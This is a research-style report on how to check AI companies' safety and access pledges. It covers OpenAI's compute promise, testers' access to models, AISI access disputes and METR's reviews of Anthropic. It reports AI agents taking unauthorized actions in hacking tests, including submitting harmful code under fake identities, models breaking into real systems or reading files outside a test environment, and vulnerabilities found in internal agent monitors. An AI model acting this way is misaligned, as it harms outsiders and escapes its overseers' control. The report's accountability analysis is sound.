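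Scott also complained that the headline figure mixed grant equivalents for some items with cash flows for others, which he called adding up "apples and pears". This was true when he wrote it in 2019, but the committee agreed on grant-equivalent rules for debt relief in 2020 and for private sector instruments in 2023. The figures for 2025 are the first since the transition ended, so his objection applies mainly to earlier years.

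The 2023 rules started a new dispute. Scott (2024), in *Making nonsense of aid measurement*, pointed out that the discount rate for buying shares in a company in China is 9.1 percent, so a donor that expects a return of 8 percent a year can report part of its investment as aid. Donors are also not allowed to report negative figures, so if one investment scores plus $10 million and another would score minus $10 million, the donor reports $10 million, not zero.

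Carsten Staur, the committee's chair, and Katrine Heggedal, who chaired its working party on statistics, had announced and defended the rules. In *Good investments create impact and jobs* (2024), they argued that private investment brings poorer countries jobs, clean energy and tax revenue, and that donors would have a reason to make bad investments if only failed ones counted as aid. They shared the concern about inflated figures but considered the rules a reasonable compromise that would make donors' reporting clearer and easier to compare.

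Their reply shows that such investments can be useful, but Scott asked whether they cost the donor anything. A profitable investment can do a great deal of good at no cost to the donor. Reporting the donor's effort separately from the benefit would help both sides. An AI company that invests in a start-up making safety tools should also report the two separately, because it may profit from the investment.

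### Donors write the rules that score them

A complaint about who makes the rules underlies these technical disputes. The committee's members are the donors, and they decide by consensus what they may count as aid. In a letter published with the reply in *The ongoing debate on the reform of the definition* (Scott and Pipa, 2019), Scott blamed finance ministries for seeking "more ODA credit for less real outlay" and objected that politicians were settling technical questions without the necessary expertise. For three years, the committee did not routinely publish its papers on statistics, so outside experts could not warn of mistakes in time.

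Susanna Moorehead, who then chaired the committee, answered that political compromises are "always and inevitably a bit messy". She denied that the discussions were secret and noted that the OECD publishes totals under both the old and the new methods.

Publishing both totals is a safeguard. Donors also report their aid project by project, which let Oxfam apply stricter rules to the OECD's data. Outsiders usually have no such data for recalculating an AI company's pledge.

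### Oxfam's estimate, step by step

Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that the $136.7 billion of climate finance reported for 2024 represented an effort worth $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion.

First, Oxfam uses the donors' Rio markers to discount projects that are only partly about the climate. It counts 85 to 100 percent of a project's value if the project scored 2, and usually 30 to 50 percent if it scored 1. The low end of each range comes from the strictest donors. Switzerland counts 85 percent for a score of 2, and Canada and New Zealand count 30 percent for a score of 1. Development banks do not use the markers, so Oxfam accepts their climate figures in full.

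Second, they count grants in full but loans only at their grant equivalent. They count shares, guarantees, export credits and private investment as zero, because the investor expects a return or because the money does not come from a government.

| Source of money, 2024 | Reported | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, directly | $43.9 billion | $18.9–28.0 billion |
| Development banks | $50.5 billion | $9.9–11.3 billion |
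| Climate funds and other international bodies | $7.2 billion | $4.0–5.4 billion |
| Export credits | $4.6 billion | 0 |
| Private investment that public money helped to attract | $30.6 billion | 0 |
| Total, before final rounding | $136.7 billion | $32.7–44.7 billion |

The second step matters most, because Kowalzig and colleagues attribute most of the difference to loans and less to climate relevance. They give no subtotal between the two steps, but the figures for development banks support this. Oxfam did not discount these figures for climate relevance, yet they still fell by at least $39 billion. Private investment and export credits account for another $35 billion of the reduction. At the upper end of the estimate, roughly $74 billion of the $92 billion reduction is therefore unrelated to whether the projects helped the climate.

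Counting loans at face value also matters much more than the choice of discount rate. With the OECD's rates, Oxfam's estimate for 2024 would be $36.6 billion to $49.3 billion, only about $4 billion to $5 billion higher. The gap was about twice as large for 2023 and has narrowed because governments now pay more to borrow, which brings market rates closer to the OECD's.

Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official totals follow donors' agreed practice. Oxfam's estimate instead measures how much donors gave up. A loan on nearly commercial terms may pay for a solar plant that no private bank would finance, which is valuable to the borrower even if Oxfam counts the loan as almost nothing.

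### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known promise of computing power in AI safety has similar problems. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", for use over four years.

| Question | OpenAI's wording | Reading that asks least of OpenAI | Reading that asks most |
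|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of what? | Computing power "secured to date" | What it had secured by July 2023 | All the computing power it has each year |
| When? | "Over the next four years" | Mostly in the final year | 20 percent in every year |
| For which work? | "Superintelligence alignment" | Any safety work | Only the new team's research |

The wording supports the less demanding answer to the first question. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 units over the four years. It would have owed 20 units, or 2 percent of what it used. Someone who thought the company had promised a fifth of all the computing power it used would expect 200.

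The promise covers a narrower kind of work than "any safety work". OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it did not reserve all the promised computing power for the new team. But the purpose was to align superintelligence, and the company described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. It got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives repeatedly refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, or whether it would be spread evenly over time or come mostly in the fourth year.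 The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so counting chips or hours without adjusting for age can overstate a contribution, just as counting a loan at face value can overstate aid.

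In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to provide the promised 20 percent or, if it was not doing so, what share of its computing power went to safety. The Office of Senator Schatz released their letter. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company. In an August 1, 2024 post quoted by NDTV, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

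Altman's version is weaker than the original because "safety efforts" covers far more work than aligning superintelligence, so OpenAI could count work it was already doing. It is also stronger in one respect, because it leaves out "secured to date" and so sounds like a promise of a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI has.

The four years do not end until July 2027, so a checker can't yet rate the original promise "broken". OpenAI has grown so much that it could probably still provide the full amount easily. For now the rating is "unknown", because OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much it has since used for this research. Even so, the sources describe a serious failure. The company announced a team and a large amount of computing power together, then gave the team little of that computing power and closed the team within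 a year.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by whatever it covers. OpenAI could count this toward Altman's version of the promise, but hardly toward the original, since monitoring models for misbehavior is different from researching how to align superintelligence. Even if the system covered everything, it would use about a sixth of the total rather than a fifth, because it would add 20 units to every 100, making 120.

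What a company gives up by keeping such a promise also depends on how it would otherwise have used the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive but does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. In the paper's main scenario, it is best to front-load the safety research that uses computing power taken from customers. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they give a reason to care about timing. A company that provides most of its 20 percent in the fourth year may keep its promise too late for the research to influence the models it was meant for.

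### What the OpenAI Foundation has announced, approved and paid

Pledges of money are easier to follow if the checker separates what a donor has announced, what it has committed to particular recipients, and what it has paid. These amounts can differ widely, as they do for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

*OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion in October 2025 for health research and technical work on making society resilient to AI. The source is a Chinese finance column that discloses using AI to write the article. The figures on grants come from the Foundation's tax filing and statements, which the New York Times reported in December 2026 and *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026) summarized.

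| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $25 billion | October 2025, with no end date in these accounts |
| Approved | $1 billion | About April to early December 2026 |
| Paid | Hundreds of millions of dollars | By early December 2026 |
| Given in the previous year | About $41 million | 2025 |

The Foundation has approved about 4 percent of the $25 billion it announced. At $1 billion every eight months, it would take almost 17 years to approve the full amount, counting what it has already approved. It may well speed up, since it gave only about $7.6 million in 2024. But the promise has no end date, so the Foundation would not break it by moving slowly.

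Headlines about the filing called the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The total is what the Foundation might be able to give, at share prices that could change, and belongs in none of the three stages.

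The purpose of the grants needs checking too. Nearly all of the money the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organizations. It came from a fund announced at $50 million, so a checker would ask what happened to the other $9.5 million. In October 2026 the Foundation chose 163 more groups to share another $50 million, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants support local services, the arts and journalism, so they should not count as money for AI safety.

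OpenAI itself has made a smaller pledge that is much easier to check, a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research. Its announcement names the organization helping to administer the grant and the recipient, a fund called The Alignment Project that the UK's AI Security Institute created. Anyone can ask them whether the money arrived. The checker should record this grant under the company so that it isn't also counted in the Foundation's total.

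### Ten million dollars in cloud credits

AI companies often give credits for their own services instead of cash. Suppose a company announces $10 million in cloud credits for safety researchers, valued at list price, the public price before any discounts. The researchers use 60 percent before the credits expire. Providing the service costs the company 30 percent of list price.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
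|---|---|---|
| Announced | List price | $10 million |
| Used | 60% of $10 million | $6 million |
| Cost to the company | 30% of $6 million | $1.8 million |

The company gave up $1.8 million, less than a fifth of the headline figure. The 30 percent is an estimate. The real cost might be little more than the electricity if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, but if the company turned away paying customers to make room, it also lost their revenue.

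The value to the researchers is separate and depends on what they would have done without the credits. If they would have bought the same service at list price, the credits saved them $6 million. If they would have bought it from a competitor at half the price, the credits saved them $3 million. Researchers who could not have afforded the service may have used the credits to do work that was impossible before. Cash would have let researchers choose their supplier, as the Foundation's community grants do. Credits may also win the company future customers.

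List price has the same weakness as the fixed discount rates in aid, because the giver helps set it. If the company raised its prices 20 percent, it could announce the same computing power as a gift of $12 million. A checker should therefore ask for the number of chip-hours by type of chip, the expiry date, and the price large customers actually pay. If the company will not disclose its costs, the checker can still report how much computing power the researchers used and value it at the best price available elsewhere.

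## Checking promises of access to models and to the benefits of AI

Researchers who get free credits and government institutes that test models before release both depend on which models the company lets them use and what it lets them publish. A company can truthfully announce that it "gave access" on very different terms, so a checker has to find out what the recipient received. Promises to bring AI to people in poorer countries need the same check.

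### What to record about an outside test

A company can say that independent experts tested its model before release whether they had limited or extensive access. For example, one tester might have three days with the version that customers will later use and be barred from publishing anything. Another might have four weeks with the model's safeguards removed, see the company's own test results and write a public report.

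To tell such cases apart, a checker records who tested the model, which version, how long before release they got it, what tools they had, which safeguards were off, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for describing testers' access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives testers everything inside the model and lets them retrain it. The paper defines three overall levels of access by combining these types with how much information and time testers get.

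They believe "best practice" in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers means the lowest level of access, which is black-box access with minimal information. A company that claims to follow best practice may therefore have shown its testers very little.

The version of a model that testers get matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Testers can measure that ability better with a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. Time matters because testers need to adapt their tests to the model and repeat those that fail for technical reasons, and they can more easily miss a dangerous ability when they rush. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and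 colleagues.

Companies have reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

Those measures protect the company from the tester, but deeper access also requires a secure place to use it, because a model under test can endanger outsiders. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

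### What the companies disclose

The most detailed public answers come from a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered most fully.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers named | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, among others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among others |
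| Deepest access | Helpful-only version without filters; visible reasoning for testers who need it | Safety filters off |
| Payment | Free credits as needed | Pays testers, whatever they conclude |
| Limits on use | Higher than for customers, but capped | The same |
| Testers' prompts and results | Deleted on request, if technically possible | Not logged |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve findings from before the release | Google publishes a summary and decides what goes in it |

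The difference in the second row matters most, because turning off the filters around a model does not undo its training to refuse. Google's testers may therefore have seen less of what Gemini could do.

In its answers, OpenAI lists the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, but lists Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. A checker should ask what financial ties those three have. OpenAI does not regard its free credits as a financial incentive, because testers mainly use them for the tests.

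Anthropic named AISI as a tester of hacking abilities and otherwise referred to its published documents. Meta named eight outside firms, but one of them, Scale AI, was not fully independent of Meta, which had bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025.

Two of the companies surveyed gave their longest-running tester two to three weeks. That is much better than a few days, but other testers may have had less. OpenAI said that outsiders finished their tests only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. A test can therefore come before the public release and still be too late to prevent harm inside the company.

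OpenAI's rules let anyone publish tests of a released model without the company's approval. METR published its own report on pre-release testing and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. Such a statement from the tester is much stronger evidence than a company's summary.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and all these companies have released newer models since. Anthropic reported that an external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra went through "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". These statements are evidence that outsiders tested both models, but a checker would need to know who the testers were, when they did the tests and on what terms before comparing these releases with the earlier ones.

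### Early access for governments

Britain set up its institute in November 2023, the month Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies made the Bletchley promise to "deepen" early access. The American equivalent reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

The Trump administration kept the American program but changed its terms. In May 2026 the US institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" supplied versions of their models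 with reduced or no safeguards.

That figure is good evidence that the access was real. But without a list of models and dates, outsiders can't tell whether the institute tested every major release or tested a few models many times. To check whether the renegotiation weakened the older agreements, they would need both texts to compare clause by clause.

The government has also been secretive about a newer program. In August 2026, it finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give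 key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

The institute's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the institute, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if a company gives a government tester everything it promised, the public may not learn what the tester found.

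Britain's access was interrupted in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, to selected American organizations without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test these models either.

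Two days after those launches, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

This does not fully explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restricted that one to American organizations too. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it was not applied consistently.

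The White House dropped its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the press reports of the request (September 24) and those of its withdrawal (October 11). Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least five weeks.

"Restored" may also be too strong. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported only that American developers could again share models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration. A list from AISI of the models it has received since October 11, with dates, would show whether they have resumed sharing them.

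A checker should record the result and the cause separately, as election researchers do when they score a pledge. Anthropic withheld a model whose predecessor AISI had tested, so it did not deepen AISI's access. If the US government caused this, Anthropic deserves less blame, but AISI still did not get the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models.

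### Five counts, from announcement to usefulness

Promised access can fail at several points between the announcement and the benefit. A checker can count what the company announced, what it contracted to provide, what it made available, what the recipient used, and what was useful to the recipient. The two Mythos models show why these counts need to be separate.

| Count | AISI and Mythos 5 | AISI and Mythos 5.1, before release | Record that would settle it |
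|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes, in general terms, in 2023 | The same | Text of the Bletchley promise |
| Contracted | Unknown | Unknown | Signed agreement between AISI and Anthropic |
| Made available | Yes | No | Dated confirmation from AISI |
| Used | Yes, in some of 122 test runs | No | AISI's test log |
| Useful | Yes | No | AISI's findings and what changed because of them |

Counting only announcements would reveal no difference between the two models. The agreement matters because it could show whether Anthropic had to provide every new model or could choose which ones to provide.

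The Mythos 5 test was useful partly because it exposed problems. With internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to win over its maintainer, but a human rejected the code. According to Ticong, Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, and tightened its containment and monitoring.

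Tests are also more useful before a launch, when safeguards are easiest to improve. AISI's findings led Anthropic to improve its safeguards on earlier models. If AISI doesn't receive Mythos 5.1 until months after launch, it may learn just as much about the model, but the public will have gone without any resulting improvements in the meantime.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers never get early access and have to test the product everyone else uses. This has drawbacks even when the company cooperates. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that limits on use may leave researchers with too few results to draw statistical conclusions. If the company then replaces the model, nobody can repeat the test.

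Researchers may also break a company's terms of use by trying to make a model misbehave. A promise to protect them would mean not closing their accounts or suing them for testing in good faith. This differs from the White House commitment to reward people who report flaws, because a company can pay for some reports and still ban the people who send others. OpenAI permits researchers to publish tests of its released models, but they can still lose their accounts.

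The first step in checking a promise of access for researchers is to read the company's dated legal terms. They should cover tests for dangerous abilities as well as for ordinary security flaws, and name someone who can hear an appeal. The terms establish only what the company announced. Evidence that it kept the promise would be a log of the accounts it closed for suspected misuse, showing how many belonged to researchers and how many it reopened. Researchers can keep their own list of closures to compare with the company's.

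### The New Delhi commitments

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. TIME noted that the commitments did not openly mention earlier summits' efforts to address AI's risks. The new commitments do not cancel the Bletchley or Seoul promises, so a checker should keep scoring those too.

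The companies made two commitments. The first is to publish anonymized, combined data on how people use their systems (Fortune, 2026). According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the aim is to give governments evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to test AI systems in more languages and in the settings where people use them, which Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* calls "multilingual and contextual evaluations".

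Publishing usage data may require little change from some signatories. Anthropic began its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, in February 2025, a year before the summit. It could keep the promise by publishing another report in the series, but that wouldn't show that the promise had any effect. New breakdowns by country, occupation or language would be better evidence of an effect, especially if they covered countries that earlier reports had left out.

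| Commitment | What would show delivery | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | A report dated after the summit, with data that outside researchers can download | The company's last report before February 2026 |
| Testing in more languages | Results for each language in a model card, including safety tests | The card for its last model before February 2026 |

The checker should look for safety tests in particular. A company could translate a general knowledge test into Hindi and report good results without finding out whether the model's safeguards work as well in Hindi as in English. DGA Group describes the commitment as including safety testing, so a card with only general language scores should get partial credit.

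### Pledges to poorer countries and the recipients' own records

Better testing in more languages does not by itself give anyone access. Bengio and colleagues estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Companies can promise free services, credits, computing power or funds to narrow this gap, and these promises can be checked on the same five counts.

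Suppose a company promises a free AI assistant to 1,000 clinics in a poorer country. The numbers below are invented.

| Count | Clinics | Who has the best record |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1,000 | The company |
| Contracted | 600 | Both, in the signed agreements |
| Made available | 450 | The clinics, which know whether the service works on their equipment |
| Used in the past month | 200 | The company, from its usage data |
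| Useful | 80 | The clinics |

The company could report any of the first four numbers without lying. It might even report that more than 450 clinics have access by counting accounts it created for clinics without a reliable internet connection. 120 clinics use the assistant but don't find it useful, perhaps because it makes mistakes in the local language or recommends medicines they cannot get. A company looking only at its usage data would count these clinics as successes.

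Even 80 clinics may overstate the promise's effect. If 30 of them already used a free chatbot for the same work, the promise gave those 30 only the difference between the two services. A checker should ask each clinic what it used before the program began. The value of credits also depends on the price the recipient would otherwise have paid.

In aid statistics, a donor's record can differ widely from a recipient's. The agreed rules let donors count the cost of supporting refugees at home as aid, but a finance ministry in a poorer country would find none of that money in the aid it had received. Both records are correct, but checking how much aid arrived requires the ministry's.

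Recipients' records can also be too favorable. A clinic that hopes to keep a free service has a reason to praise it, and an institute that depends on a company's goodwill may avoid complaining in public. During the dispute over Mythos 5.1, Britain's Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but Ticong reported that officials were concerned in private.

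The solution is to agree in advance what recipients will report and when, so that nobody has to decide whether to complain. A pledge to clinics could require each clinic to tell an independent body, on set dates, which tools it received, whether they worked and how often staff used them. AISI could similarly publish the date it received each model and how many days it had before release, without revealing anything about the model.

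## Evidence from inside the company: outside reviewers, staff and legal duties

A testing institute or a clinic can confirm what a company gave it, but many promises don't involve giving anything to an outsider. If a company says it guards its model weights, spends a certain share of its computing power on safety or would hold back a dangerous model, the evidence is inside the company.

Security is the clearest example of a commitment that is hard to check from outside, because a company can describe its defenses without showing that they would stop an attacker. Only the company's own accounts would show its spending, so the finding on OpenAI's 20 percent promise is still "unknown". It is even harder to tell whether an internal review could have stopped a release. If every review ends in approval, either every model was safe enough or nobody had the power to refuse, and the system card looks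 the same in both cases.

Sometimes the company itself doesn't know about a lapse. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

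Outsiders can learn what happens inside a company if it lets reviewers in, if staff disclose what they know, or if a law compels it to hand over records. Reviewers may see a great deal, but the company sets the terms of their access. Staff rarely see the whole company. Regulators can require answers, but they keep much of what they collect confidential.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work is the best-documented example of outside review. Its *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

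In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but other evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR published a review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It told readers to use the first, because otherwise a company that fixed its report after a complaint would seem to have got it right from the start.

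The October 20 review covered misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk low. But they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the same reasoning may not hold for a more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

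Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. However, it had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The evaluators had much more to work with for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project, which lasted from August 12 to October 29. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

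METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A combined measure of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it was also unclear how far the gains extended to open-ended work.

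METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On those figures, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If the overall pace had tripled, the factor would be about 2.1. METR's estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace.

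Readers can check only part of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and to say whether its findings depended on what was cut. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

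Anthropic's reason is serious, since the best evidence of faster research may also show competitors how to achieve it. Anthropic could give the unredacted evidence to a second reviewer, who would write down a conclusion before seeing METR's. The public still could not read the evidence, but it would learn whether the two reviewers agreed.

### Where inside evidence changed the picture

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its policy. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a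 speedup of 1.97.

The public sentence was literally true of that estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. "About two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Nothing public shows whether the review prompted the announcement.

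Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That reading no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included. Someone who tracks progress through product launches may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a company's own search missed. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and that it contained a fourth incident,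 from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. The company had published its original count in good faith, but the search was incomplete, so an auditor should ask what a search covered as well as what it found.

METR has also tested security directly. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, had a similar result. Tests like these are needed to show how well a monitoring system works, because a published description can show only that it exists.

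### Evaluators in the company's offices

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. That is an improvement on the terms of the October 20 review.

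Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

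METR's record answers part of this criticism. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October. It also reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, so it hardly needs Anthropic's money. But METR has no power to stop a release, and it needs Anthropic's permission to carry out its reviews. The company could end the arrangement after a damaging review. A fixed-term contract that the company could not end early without publishing its reasons would make that threat less effective.

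### Proposals for standing auditors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) aims to make outside audits routine for every frontier developer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. It develops methods and standards for audits but does not conduct them itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to information that is not public. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited examination of a particular system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It treats the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the next level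 up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Labels like these would make it easier to compare audits, because calling them all "independent review" hides differences in what the reviewers could check. For example, METR's October review relied on a document that Anthropic had written, so METR could detect weak arguments but not false records. The November assessment added interviews and internal data, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

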